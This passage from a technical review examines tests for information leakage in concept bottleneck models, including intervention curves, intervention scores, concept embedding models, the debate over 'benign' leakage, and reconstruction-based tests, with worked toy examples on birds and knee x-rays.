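Sun and colleagues measured leakage by removing the concepts that contributed most to the predictions. They expected a model with less leakage to lose accuracy faster. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest on both CIFAR-100 and a set of flower photographs. A linear model with random "concepts" lost accuracy slowly. With the top tenth of its concepts removed, its accuracy was still about 20% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on the flowers. This test detects information spread over many units, but it gives the wrong answer when the leak is concentrated. In the running example, removing the only unit reduces accuracy from 100% to 50% at once, which would be scored as strong resistance to leakage. The experiment also compared SupCBM only with LaBo, the random model and a SupCBM variant with a trained head, so it did not measure leakage in a model that passes on zeros and ones.

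SupCBM reached 70.11% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 85.98% on the bird dataset, close to the 70.10% and 86.41% of classifiers that used the image features directly. These results are therefore not evidence that its concept layer restricts information. The layer could have preserved accuracy because its concepts are good or because its units encode the class itself.

Later work has mostly changed how models represent or compress concepts. Almudévar and colleagues describe hard values as an improvised information bottleneck and point to stochastic CBMs, which, like the autoregressive model, represent dependencies between concepts. Modelling these dependencies better should make impossible combinations of concepts rarer, but a model can still encode unintended information in plausible errors. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* claims a large reduction in leakage across six model families,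 including hard ones, but OIS barely changed for its independently trained hard CBM on the bird data.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead divides the concepts among the nodes of a decision tree, so that each prediction uses only the concepts along one path. Its result for a flat layer resembles that of Srivastava and colleagues. Random concepts are very probably enough to separate the classes once their number is on the order of d, the number of image features. In a tree with m nodes, each node needs its own set of that size, so the total is m times larger. This result is for random projections, which are continuous. Hard concepts would also strictly limit each node, because r zeros and ones carry at most r bits. A node with five hard concepts could distinguish at most 32 cases, whereas a single continuous value has no such limit.

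## Replacing predicted concepts with their true values

Rounding leaves the encoder's mistakes in place, and those mistakes can form a code. Replacing every concept value with its true label removes the mistakes as well, so the layer then holds nothing beyond the labels. Koh and colleagues introduced this replacement to simulate an expert who corrects the model, and researchers have since used it as a test for leakage:

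1. The tester runs the frozen encoder on labelled examples and measures the existing head's accuracy on its outputs ĉ.
2. The tester picks a set S of concepts and overwrites their values with the true labels. The value of concept i is now c_i if i is in S, and ĉ_i otherwise.
3. The tester runs the frozen head on these mixed values and records its accuracy.
4. The tester adds concepts to S, singly or in groups, until S contains all of them, and plots accuracy against the number replaced.

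The plot is called an intervention curve. If the units carry only their own concepts, the replacements correct errors, and the curve should rise or stay level. A falling curve suggests that the head uses information that the labels lack. In the running example, the true label equals the rounded output, so replacement has the same effect as hardening, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Once S contains every concept, the prediction is f(c) and no longer depends on the encoder, so the end of the curve tests only the head. An independently trained head does as well there as its training allows, no matter how much surplus information the encoder puts into the layer.

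### Knees and birds

On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced the ten concepts in a fixed order chosen using validation data. Replacing two of them reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model had the lowest error, although it had done slightly worse than the others before any replacement.

As a control, Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model with a concept weight λ of 0.01 instead of 1. Its error rose slightly when true values replaced its predictions, and they concluded that its concept values did not match the true concepts well. More generally, they suggested that replacement might help sequential and joint models less because the heads of these models learn from predicted values, which are distributed differently from true ones.

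When Koh and colleagues swapped the three-layer head for a linear one, replacing predicted concepts with their true values helped less, even in the independent model, whose head had been trained on true values and so received familiar inputs. They could not explain why. A linear head may fit the relation between the true concepts and the grade less well, and this could go unnoticed until the tester removes the errors in the predicted concepts.

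The heads of the sequential and joint bird models take logits, so Koh and colleagues set each replaced concept's logit to its 95th percentile if the concept was true and its 5th if it was false. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later did the same. Koh and colleagues replaced related concepts, such as all the wing colours, together, and replaced only concepts visible in the photograph. Accuracy improved substantially for the independent and sequential models but not for the joint one. A joint model whose head took probabilities improved, although its error before any replacement was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used logits.

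The joint logit model may have failed because of leakage or, as Koh and colleagues suspected, because the percentiles were a poor substitute for true values. Percentiles work especially badly for rare attributes. If fewer than 5% of photographs show an attribute, even the 95th percentile is probably the output for a photograph without it, so a tester trying to set the attribute to "true" would enter a value typical of "false".

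### The intervention score

Accuracy on the true labels can be low simply because the concepts don't determine the task. Parisini and colleagues allow for this with an intervention score:

intervention score = A(f\*, c) − A(f, c),

where A is accuracy on held-out examples, f is the model's own head, and f\* is a new head trained on the true concepts. If the new head reaches 60% and the model's own head also reaches 60%, the score is zero, because the existing head does as well as the labels allow. If the new head reaches 95%, the score is 35 percentage points. Without the first term, a tester could not tell a weak concept set from a head that misuses a good one. The new head should be of the same type as the old one, or the score will also include the difference between, for example, a linear and a non-linear head.

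The first term can make the score miss leakage. In the running example, the true concept contains no information about the label, so the new head and the existing head after replacement are both right 50% of the time. The intervention score is therefore zero, even though the unit leaks the entire label and the curve falls by 50 points. The score can only detect a failure to use the information about the label in the true concepts, so a tester should report the curve as well.

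### Bird labels without smoothing

The species-level bird labels make the test easy to pass, because replacing all the concepts gives the head the species' list of attributes, which nearly identifies the species. Koh and colleagues make a related point, calling their bird results optimistic because they assume that all birds of a species share the same attributes and that experts identify those attributes without mistakes.

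An informal study, written up while still in progress, instead kept the labels that annotators had given to each photograph. These labels are much noisier and can differ between photographs of the same species. The table gives the study's approximate accuracies on test photographs.

| Training | Predicted concepts | All concepts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70% | 15% |
| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
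| Independent | near 0% | 50% (or 40%) |

The study gives two figures for the independent model after replacement, 50% in one place and 40% in another. It also describes the replacement values both as the original labels and as averages over training labels, which may explain the difference.

The independent model's head was trained on true labels, so its accuracy after replacement can be the first term of the intervention score. The score is then about 35 points for the joint model and 20 for the sequential one, or 25 and 10 using the lower figure for the independent model's accuracy. The joint model's 55-point drop in accuracy overstates how badly it fails, because even a head trained on true labels gets at most about half the species right.

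Some of what remains may not be due to leakage. The independent head scored close to zero on predicted concepts, which the study attributes to severe overfitting to the training set. This head never received leaked information in training, so it could not have learned to depend on it. Yet a sequential head reached 40% on the outputs of an encoder trained in the same way, so those outputs contained useful information that the independent head could not use. A head can therefore lose around 40 points when the values it receives differ from those it learned from. The joint model's fall to 15% could include a similar loss in the opposite direction.

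The accuracies before replacement are better evidence of leakage. The joint model reached 70%, compared with 50% for a head given the labels themselves. An encoder can legitimately beat noisy labels by recognising an attribute that the annotator missed, but the sequential encoder could do this too, and the head using its predictions reached only 40%. Most of the 30-point gap between the joint and sequential models probably comes from information that joint training added to the layer.

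The study also found that adding dropout to the encoder consistently raised accuracy after full replacement, the opposite of what its author had expected. Because an ordinary training setting like dropout can change the result, comparisons between models are more reliable when the models share such settings.

### Low accuracy without leakage

The running example shows that good performance on the true concepts does not rule out leakage, as Parisini and colleagues claim. They also claim that poor performance always indicates leakage, but this has exceptions. In the table, "labels" means the recorded concept labels that the tester puts into the layer. The last column shows whether the units carry anything beyond the real concepts they are named after.

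| Case | Predictions, own head | Labels, own head | Labels, new head | Score | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit in the confidence | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | yes |
| One label in ten is wrong | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 | no |
| One of two signs badly recorded | 100% | 70% | 90% | 20 | no |
| Logits replaced with 0 and 1 | 100% | 62.5% | 100% | 37.5 | no |
| Important concept hard to see | 80% | 80% | 100% | 20 | no |

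The second case is the earlier example of a unit that predicts an attribute perfectly, although 10% of the attribute's labels are wrong. Replacing the predictions with the labels adds errors, so the curve falls. The intervention score is correct here because a new head trained on the same labels also reaches only 90%. But the hidden bit also produces a score of zero with a falling curve. Carefully relabelling some of the images would distinguish label noise from leakage. With the corrected labels, accuracy would stay at 100% if noise was the cause and would still fall to 50% if the unit leaked.

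Noise can also raise the score itself. Suppose an inflamed knee is always both swollen and warm, and annotators recorded swelling wrongly in 30% of cases and warmth in 10%. The units for swelling and warmth both predict the real signs perfectly, so they always agree, and the head could rely on either. If it relies on swelling, its accuracy is 70% when it is given the labels as input. A new head trained on the labels learns to rely on warmth and reaches 90%.

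The fourth case is the earlier example of a head that adds three logits of 3 or −3. As with hardening, substituting typical outputs rather than 0 and 1 avoids the false alarm.

In the last case, the score is positive because the layer had too little information about concept 1 during training, even though the labels aren't noisy and the values are familiar. The label equals concept 1, which is so hard to see that its unit is right only 60% of the time. Concept 2 matches the label 80% of the time, and its unit is always right. If the errors are independent, a head does best by following unit 2. When the true values replace the predicted ones, that head still follows unit 2 and stays at 80% accuracy, while a new head trained on the true values learns to use concept 1 and reaches 100%.

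The claim is more reliable when the labels are accurate, the encoder predicts every concept well, and the substituted values are typical of the encoder's outputs. The true and predicted values then differ only slightly, so a head that fails on the true values probably depended on those differences.

A tester can check for unfamiliar values by shuffling each unit's outputs among images with the same true label for its concept, as for the CTL, and then running the frozen head on the shuffled outputs. This keeps the usual spread of values but breaks their link to anything else in the image. The hidden-bit model's accuracy still falls to 50%, while the model with logits of 3 and −3 stays at 100%. The control is imperfect because shuffling each unit separately can combine values that never occur together.

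Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the evidence for leakage making models less interpretable is often inconclusive. Intervention curves are an example, since the same fall in a curve can have several causes. Parisini and colleagues found that their leakage scores strongly predict behaviour under replacement. This supports the scores as predictors of how a model responds to correction, but it can't fully validate them as measures of leakage, because replacement itself gives false positives and false negatives.

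### Partly corrected concepts

Between the two ends of the curve, the head receives a mixture of predicted and true values. This mixture can differ from the head's training inputs even if the concept set is complete. If the encoder mistakes a furry animal for a scaly one and the tester corrects only "fur", the layer represents an animal with both fur and scales. Accuracy may drop and then recover once the tester corrects "scales" too. Replacing related concepts as a group, as Koh and colleagues did for the birds, prevents the most obvious contradictions.

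Verghese and colleagues measure such drops with

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the model's average task loss after replacing the concepts in S, and R_∅ is its loss before any replacement. A positive value means that the corrections have made the predictions worse. The value can be positive for a few corrections and negative once every concept is correct, or the reverse.

They studied CBMs with a side channel, whose values stay fixed during replacement. In an artificial task with five named concepts, they could test all 32 sets of replacements and all 120 orders. Without special training, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. When the task depended more on unnamed concepts, the loss after full replacement was higher relative to the start, but the largest harm along the way did not change. In this experiment, the final loss relative to the start was therefore a better indicator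 of missing concepts than the largest harm. Missing concepts also encourage leakage.

The experiments on bird photographs used 80 different sets of 50 concepts and 512 random replacement orders for each model. Full replacement raised the loss of ordinary models by 0.0198 on average. In models that had also been optimised for full replacement, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, so they would pass a test that measured only the loss after full replacement. Yet in 91.2% of their replacement orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point. That figure counts any increase, and the harm was usually small, with the largest increase averaging 0.0054. On these photographs, less complete concept sets were associated with more harm both during replacement and at the end.

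A single curve can hide these drops, because it shows one order or an average over many. An order chosen on validation data will tend to put the most helpful corrections first. The endpoint, where every concept has been corrected, doesn't depend on the order, so it is easier to compare between models, but a user who corrects only three of 112 concepts won't reach it.

### Agents that act through concepts

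Some researchers have applied the test to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn rewards. The network that chooses an agent's actions, called a policy, can also have a concept layer. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained such policies jointly on the rewards and on concept labels from the simulator. In one game, Clean Up, several agents share a grid with apples and pollution. The concepts were the agents' positions and orientations and the positions of the nearest apple and pollution.

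To test for leakage, Grupen overwrote every concept estimate with the simulator's value at each time step. Over 100 test runs with five random seeds, the average reward fell very slightly. Grupen concluded that there may be some leakage but that the agents mostly encode the true concepts.

The simulator's labels contain no annotation errors, which removes one source of false alarms. But if the policy's concept estimates were inaccurate and carried no unintended information, replacing them with the true values should have raised its reward. The slight fall in reward could therefore combine a gain from more accurate concepts with a larger loss from removing unintended information. A policy trained on the true values would have provided the missing comparison. Rewards are also harder to interpret than accuracy, because a changed action leads to a different situation and can affect the rest of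 the game.

Grupen compared the joint policies with a sequential version in a cooking game and found similar rewards, so the joint policies there did not seem to gain much by adding information to the layer. In several games, policies with a concept layer also earned as much as ordinary policies when the concept weight was 0.5 or less. Grupen takes this as evidence that the concepts are sufficient for the task, but the evidence is weak because leaked information could make up for missing concepts.

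Grupen also checked whether unfamiliar values could explain why overwriting an agent's estimate of its teammate's orientation had sharply reduced the reward in the cooking game. One replacement was the average set of logits for the teammate's most common orientation. The others contained the same numbers rearranged to indicate less common orientations. Performance fell with every replacement, so an unfamiliar orientation was probably not the cause. However, all the replacements had familiar magnitudes, so the check provides less evidence about values on an unfamiliar scale.

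Replacing more concepts can also lower performance in games. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested concept policies in a two-against-two game, in simulation and in the real world. Replacing every concept except "strategy" produced a lower win rate than replacing only "orientation" and "position", which the paper calls unexpected. This could have happened because the corrected values conflicted with the uncorrected strategy estimate, whether or not any unit leaked unintended information.

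### A leak with a backup

A head can use leaked information and still pass if it can also get the same answer from the true concepts. Suppose the task is to flag knees with a bone spur, so the label equals concept 1, and half of the knees have a spur. Concept 2 is calcification, which is also present in half of the knees and is unrelated to spurs. In the training data, the clinic stamped a letter on every x-ray that showed a spur.

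The encoder predicts both concepts correctly, but the stamp also affects its confidence about calcification. Unit 2 outputs 0.8 or 0.2 if there is a stamp, and 0.9 or 0.1 if there isn't. The head adds one number from each unit and predicts a spur if the total is positive. Unit 1 contributes +1 for a spur and −1 for no spur. Unit 2 contributes +2 if its output is near 0.8 or 0.2, −2 if it is near 0.9 or 0.1, and nothing if it is 0 or 1.

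| X-ray | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spur, stamp | +1 | +2 | +3 | right |
| No spur, no stamp | −1 | −2 | −3 | right |
| Spur, both concepts replaced | +1 | 0 | +1 | right |
| No spur, both concepts replaced | −1 | 0 | −1 | right |
| Spur, no stamp | +1 | −2 | −1 | wrong |
| No spur, stamp | −1 | +2 | +1 | wrong |

On data from this clinic, accuracy is 100% both before and after replacement, regardless of the order in which the tester replaces the concepts. A new head also reaches 100%, so the intervention score is zero. The model passes even though the stamp influences every prediction more than the spur does. Training could favour a backup like the stamp because cross-entropy keeps falling as the total moves further from zero, even when every prediction is already right.

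Some other tests would detect this leak. Unit 2 carries 1 bit about the label and its true concept carries none, so the CTL is 0.5. A sufficiently flexible probe could also predict spurs from unit 2. The conditional measure would miss the leak because the true concepts already determine the label.

X-rays from a second clinic that stamps at random would expose the leak in the head's predictions. Half of these X-rays have a stamp or a spur but not both, so accuracy falls to 50%. Both concepts are still correct after rounding, so a radiologist looking at the layer would find nothing to correct. Replacing both concepts with their true values then raises accuracy to 100%, and the whole gain comes from overwriting the calcification value, even though it already rounded correctly. A tester can look for this pattern by counting predictions that change when the replaced value was already correct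 after rounding.

Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds, a dataset with a similar shift, by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. During training each species had its own type of place, and at test time they shuffled the pairings. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the three CBMs misclassified between 48.2% and 49.6%. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds during training and is less strongly linked to any one of them.

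About 7% of the CBMs' concept predictions on these images were wrong, so their species errors alone don't measure leakage. Replacing only the wrong concepts with their true values would remove that source of error. If many species predictions were still wrong when every rounded concept was right, the confidence values would be a likely cause, although the head might also have learned the relation between concepts and species badly.

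Shifted images don't help if the encoder computes both routes from the same evidence, for example by using the spur to set the confidence of the calcification unit. The two routes then agree on every x-ray. The tester can still make them conflict inside the layer by overwriting unit 1 with the opposite of its true value and leaving unit 2 unchanged. This would reverse every prediction if the head used only concept 1, but it reverses none in this example because unit 2 contributes more than unit 1. If unit 2 contributed only +0.5 or −0.5, every prediction would reverse and the leak would be visible only in the head's scores, which would be 0.5 away from zero instead of 1. The tester should therefore record these scores as well as the final predictions.

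## Models that pass the ground-truth test while carrying extra information

When each concept is a single number, overwriting that number with the true label removes any extra information it carried. A concept embedding model (CEM) uses a vector for each concept, and a correction changes only part of what the vector holds. The model can therefore become more accurate with every corrected concept and still pass a lot of unlabelled information to its head. Parisini and colleagues criticize CEMs for this, while Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the right kind of leakage is harmless and that accurate models often need it.

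### Two vectors for each concept

A CEM makes a prediction as follows:

1. For each concept i, the encoder computes two vectors from the image, v_i⁺ for "present" and v_i⁻ for "absent". In Espinosa Zarlenga's bird models, each vector has 16 numbers.
2. A scoring function turns the two vectors into a probability p̂_i that the concept is present. A user looking at the model's concepts sees only this probability.
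3. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to the probability: ĉ_i = p̂_i v_i⁺ + (1 − p̂_i) v_i⁻.
4. The head predicts the label from all the mixed vectors. With 22 concepts, it receives 352 numbers.

To correct a concept, the user sets p̂_i to 1 or 0, so the head receives v_i⁺ or v_i⁻ unmixed. But the encoder computed both vectors from the image, so either can contain any information the encoder extracted from it.

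In the running example, the label is the hidden bit h, and the concept c carries no information about h. Suppose the encoder outputs v⁺ = (1, h) and v⁻ = (0, h), and the predicted probability is always 0.9 or 0.1.

| True concept c | Hidden bit h (the label) | Probability shown | Mixed vector | Vector after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | (0.9, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | (0.9, 1) | (1, 1) |
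| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | (0.1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The correction sets the first number to 1 or 0 and leaves the second unchanged. A head that uses the second number is right every time, both before and after the correction. With a single-number unit, the same correction cut accuracy to 50%. The leak is also harder to notice here, because the displayed probability no longer varies with h.

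The tester can expose the extra information by instead taking both vectors from another image with the same true concept, which is the within-group shuffle applied to whole vectors. The second number then matches the label only half the time, and accuracy falls to 50%.

### Random corrections during training

Developers usually train CEMs with RandInt. For each concept at each training step, RandInt has a 25% chance of replacing the predicted probability with the true label. Probabilistic CBMs, a related design that also uses vectors, do the same with a 50% chance. The head therefore trains on mixtures of predicted and true values, like those it receives when a tester corrects some of the concepts.

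RandInt doesn't discourage the leak in the table, because each replacement leaves the second number intact and the head needs that number to predict the label. Whether or not RandInt has replaced the concept, the task penalty can approach zero with the second number but is 0.693 without it.

On an incomplete version of the bird task, Espinosa Zarlenga found that a CEM trained with RandInt became more accurate as true values replaced its concept predictions, while a CEM trained without RandInt did not. The two models have the same architecture and the same capacity for extra information, so the difference in the test results came from training. When the models had all 112 concepts, the CEM trained without RandInt improved, but only slightly.

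Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs leak at every hyperparameter setting and concluded that they are not interpretable. Because mutual-information estimates depend on the number of dimensions, a CEM's score can't be compared directly with an ordinary CBM's. A tester can instead compare the CEM's score before and after shuffling whole vectors within each group, which produces vectors of the same length without the leaked information.

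### The argument for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from incomplete concept sets. If the concepts for an animal task omit scales, a model may fail to identify reptiles even with perfect concept values. Having a foundation model write the concept list doesn't solve this. Models built on such lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that the lists omit useful information in the images.

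A head that receives only pure concept values cannot recover I(y; x | c), the information that the input x gives about the target y beyond the concepts c. A designer must therefore accept lower accuracy or let the information leak, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people prioritized accuracy over interpretability.

The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose a correction changes one part of the representation of concept i, C̄_i, and leaves the remainder, R_i, unchanged. Let R stand for all the remainders together.

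- Sufficiency: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The remainders contain all the information about the label that the true concepts lack.
- Localization: I(y; C̄_i | R_i, ĉ_−i) ≈ I(y; c_i | c_−i), where −i means every concept except i. Given the rest of the layer, the correctable part of concept i adds as much about the label as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Localization fails if, for example, the remainders also encode wing colour. The correctable part would then add no information, and after someone corrected the wing colour, the head could still use the old value from the remainders.

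Both conditions hold exactly for the vectors in the table. The second number gives 1 bit about the label, which is all the information the image contains about it, and the first number adds nothing, just like the true concept. A layer that leaks the entire label therefore counts as benign. Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage with a conditional quantity that sufficiency requires to be as large as possible, so a model that satisfies sufficiency perfectly gets their worst possible score.

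Neither condition limits what else the remainders contain. They could encode a patient's sex when the task doesn't need it, or supply the missing task information from a stamp on the x-ray. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts, unfairness and loss of privacy are legitimate concerns but sets them aside as problems of neural networks in general. That is a reasonable limit for a paper about accuracy and correction, but many people want a concept layer so that they can notice such problems.

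### Training a model for full replacement

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss after full replacement to the training objective:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)],

where g(x | C := c) is the layer once every concept has its true value. The paper's slides, *Position*, give the total as L_CBM + λ_int L_int, where L_CBM is the usual loss for a CBM and λ_int sets the weight of the new term. The extra term needs one more pass through the head, and it increased a CEM's training time by about 10%.

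Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int is equivalent to achieving sufficiency, under two assumptions. The head must be able to represent the true probabilities, and after full replacement the layer must consist of the true concepts c and the remainders R. For any fixed encoder, the best head then has an average cross-entropy of

H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c).

The encoder can't change H(y | c), which depends only on the data, so it can lower the loss only by putting more information about the label into the remainders. Training that prepares a model for the replacement test therefore also rewards leakage. For the vectors in the table, L_int can't go below 0.693 unless the second number carries h, in which case it can approach zero.

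In a layer of single numbers, replacing every prediction with its true value leaves no remainder, so it erases whatever the encoder added. L_int then neither encourages nor discourages leakage, while the ordinary task loss still rewards it. One of the paper's additional experiments fits this account. In an animal identification task using only nine of the 85 available attributes, jointly trained soft CBMs with L_int were more accurate than independently trained ones before any replacement, but their accuracy dropped as true values began to replace the predictions.

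Espinosa Zarlenga treats RandInt as an implicit version of L_int, but the two methods train the head on different inputs. With 22 concepts and a replacement probability of 0.25, RandInt replaces five or six concepts at a time on average and almost never all 22, while L_int always replaces all of them.

The proof covers only sufficiency. For localization, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions when several fit the data. If training repeatedly supplies a concept's true value in one place, it is simpler for the network to use that value and devote the rest of the layer to other information than to predict the concept and store it again elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, and its best support comes from an experiment on a network with no concept training.

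In that experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons near the end of an ordinary bird classifier and assigned one concept to each. The only change was L_int, which overwrote the neurons with true concept labels during training. The neurons did not form a bottleneck, and no loss term required them to match their concepts. After training, replacing their values with true labels improved task accuracy, and their normal outputs predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.808.

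The AUC supports the hypothesis, since the neurons had partly taken on their assigned meanings. But the experiment also shows that an otherwise opaque network can, after suitable training, produce a rising intervention curve and pass the test even when most of the information reaching its head bypasses the 22 neurons.

### Twenty-two bird concepts

The paper's main comparison uses seven randomly chosen groups of bird attributes out of 28, with 22 concepts in total. The independently trained soft CBM reached 47.61% task accuracy, and the hybrid CBM, which has 500 extra unlabelled units, reached 73.31%. Both models have linear heads. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the hybrid model with λ_int = 5.

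The hybrid and independent models had almost the same average concept AUC, at 0.937 and 0.939 respectively. After several corrections, the hybrid model was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that the hybrid model probably leaks.

To test whether the models use concepts in the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.31 of the five, far above chance given that the hybrid head had 522 units. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, a difference that is not statistically significant. A hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who considers the independent model interpretable should deny that the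 hybrid one is.

The shared weights are good evidence that L_int led the head to give its largest weights to much the same concepts as a head trained on true labels. But they are weak evidence about the 500 unlabelled units, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose five named units each have a weight of 1 and a value between 0 and 1, so they contribute at most 5 to a species' score. If the unlabelled units each have a weight of 0.1, none of them would appear among the top five. Yet if they independently take the value +1 or −1, their total contribution is typically around 2.2 in either direction, and it reaches 50 if they all take the same value.

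The size of a weight is also a poor guide to a unit's importance. The named values lie between 0 and 1, while the unlabelled ones have no fixed range, and a unit whose values are ten times larger has the same effect with a tenth of the weight. Adding the same amount to a unit's weight for every species can also change the top five without changing any prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between the species' scores.

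The accuracy figures are more informative about the unlabelled units. Subtracting one model's accuracy from the other's shows that the hybrid model was right and the independent model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Better concept predictions can't explain this, since the AUCs were nearly equal. The extra information most likely came through the unlabelled units, although the hybrid model's soft concept values may have leaked some of it. Setting the 500 units to their average values and measuring the lost accuracy would test this directly.

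### What the test shows about ordinary predictions

In the hybrid model, the replacement test doesn't change the unlabelled units, so with a linear head their contribution to each species' score stays the same. A rising curve shows that the head responds sensibly to the 22 named values, but it can't show how much an ordinary prediction depends on the 500 unlabelled units.

The test can be misleading even about the named units if the head has hidden layers. Adding L_int to joint training trains the head to predict correctly from both the true concept labels and the encoder's own outputs, but the head can use a different rule for each. The head in the bone-spur example did this, using the stamp only when the calcification value was a fraction. Simplicity bias might make such a head less likely, but that would need to be checked on the model in question.

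The way Espinosa Zarlenga chose λ_int weakens the evidence further. Espinosa Zarlenga tried weights of 0, 1, 5 and 10 and kept the one with the largest area under the intervention curve on validation data. Because the model was both trained and selected for the replacement test, a good result on that test is not independent evidence about how the model works without replacements. The method is still a sensible way to build a model that responds well to correction.

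### Replies to the argument

Verghese and colleagues prove that sufficiency and localization do not prevent harmful corrections. For any amount of harm, they construct a case in which localization holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as desired, and replacing a concept with its true value raises the expected squared error by more than that amount. The theorem does not show that such cases are common.

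This can happen in a small variation on the running example. Suppose the concept value is 0 or 1 and is wrong for 10% of inputs, while the unlabelled units hold the hidden bit and a copy of the model's own concept value. Both conditions hold exactly, and a head that uses the hidden bit is always right. In ordinary training the concept value always equals its copy, so training doesn't determine what the head does when they differ. They differ when a user corrects a wrong value. If the head then gives the wrong label, correcting every wrong value lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%.

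Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that correction also depends on the head, so benign leakage is necessary but not sufficient. L_int would remove the problem in this example because it trains the head on the corrected value alongside the uncorrected copy. But in a model with many concepts, L_int trains only for the state in which all of them are correct. This helps explain the earlier result that bird models trained for full replacement still passed through harmful states in most replacement orders.

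Verghese and colleagues therefore propose a second training term, L_mono, which penalises any increase in task loss as the user corrects more concepts, so that correcting one more should never raise the average loss, whichever concepts were corrected before. Training with both L_mono and L_int made partial corrections do harm much less often and much less severely, while preserving task and concept accuracy. This makes the models safer to correct, but it doesn't reduce the information that the unlabelled units carry.

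*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) reports that current concept models fail to improve properly when someone corrects their concepts on inputs unlike the training data. In the vector example, if photographs from a new camera made the second number random, accuracy would be 50% before and after the correction, because correcting the concept does not change that number. The paper introduces a model, MixCEM, that learns to use leaked information only when it resembles what the model received in training.

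### What a user can infer from the concept values

Anyone with the independent model's 22 concept values and its head can recompute its prediction exactly, even when the prediction is wrong. Concept values and a head aren't enough to recompute the hybrid model's prediction, because that model can assign different species to two photographs with identical concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. That is true of the bird's actual species, which 22 attributes may not determine, but not of the independent model's prediction.

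The paper's other defence is that partial explanations are still useful, and that experts often explain their own decisions only partly. A birder who wants accurate identifications and the ability to correct a wing colour has good reason to prefer the hybrid model, which did better at both. But a radiologist can't use it to rule out that a diagnosis depends on a stamp, because the stamp could affect the prediction without changing any displayed value.

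A tester can measure how incomplete the explanation is by training a new classifier to predict the model's output from the displayed concept values alone. For the independent model, a classifier that copied the model's head would match its output on every photograph. For the vectors in the table, no classifier could do better than 50%, even though the model's concepts are always right and it passes the replacement test perfectly.

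## Replacing an encoding with a reconstruction of its readable content

Inserting true concept values changes two things at once. It removes surplus information from the layer and corrects the encoder's mistakes, so a gain from the corrections can hide a loss from the missing surplus. The reconstruction test keeps the mistakes and removes only what a person could not read:

1. The tester runs the frozen encoder on an input and records its encoding ĉ.
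2. A reader reduces ĉ to r, which is what a person would take from it. For a concept layer, r could be the list of concepts that the model predicts to be present.
3. A rebuilder computes a new encoding ĉ′ from r alone, without access to the input or to ĉ.
4. The tester runs the frozen head on ĉ′ and compares its outputs with those for ĉ.

If the encoder encodes a brown wing as black, r lists a black wing and ĉ′ represents one. A change in the output must then come from something r leaves out, or from rebuilt values unlike those the head was trained on.

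The simplest version is hardening, which uses the rounded values as both the reading and the rebuilt encoding. A better rebuilder gives each unit a value it would normally output, for example by drawing one at random from the unit's outputs on other inputs with the same reading. This random draw is the within-group shuffle used earlier, but with inputs grouped by the model's readings instead of the true labels. In the running example the readings match the labels, so accuracy again falls to 50%.

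The test needs no concept labels, so errors in the labels can't cause a false alarm. It gives the right answer in all five cases used earlier to compare predictions with true labels. Accuracy falls for the hidden bit and stays the same in the four cases without leakage. Random draws also reveal the leakage in the bone-spur model, which passed the true-label test because its head ignored the calcification unit when it was exactly 0 or 1. The rebuilt calcification values keep their usual size but no longer depend on the stamp, so the head gets half of the x-rays wrong.

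Keeping the mistakes also keeps any code made of mistakes, such as the watermark code that survives hardening.

### Penalising what the concept cannot predict

The minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues applies the same idea during training. A predictor gives the value that each unit should have according to its concept's true label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, this target t(c_j) is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each value, and training minimises

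L_Y + β Σ_j L_C,j + γ Σ_j (g_j(x) − t(c_j))²,

where g_j(x) is the unit's value before the noise, and β and γ are weights. The first two terms are those of an ordinary joint CBM. The third penalises the part of each value that the label does not predict.

The squared penalty comes from an upper bound on the surplus information in a unit. For any predictor q,

I(ĉ_j; x | c_j) ≤ E[D_KL(p(ĉ_j | x) ‖ q(ĉ_j | c_j))].

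D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of the unit's noisy values for one image differs from the one predicted from the label. If both are normal with a variance of 1, it equals half the squared distance between their means.

The noise prevents the encoder from using the workaround described earlier, avoiding a stronger concept penalty by hiding the same bit in a smaller difference. A shift of 0.1 to either side of the target can carry a full bit without noise, but at most ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits, with it. Even if all 112 bird units shifted by that amount, the layer would carry at most 0.8 bits of surplus.

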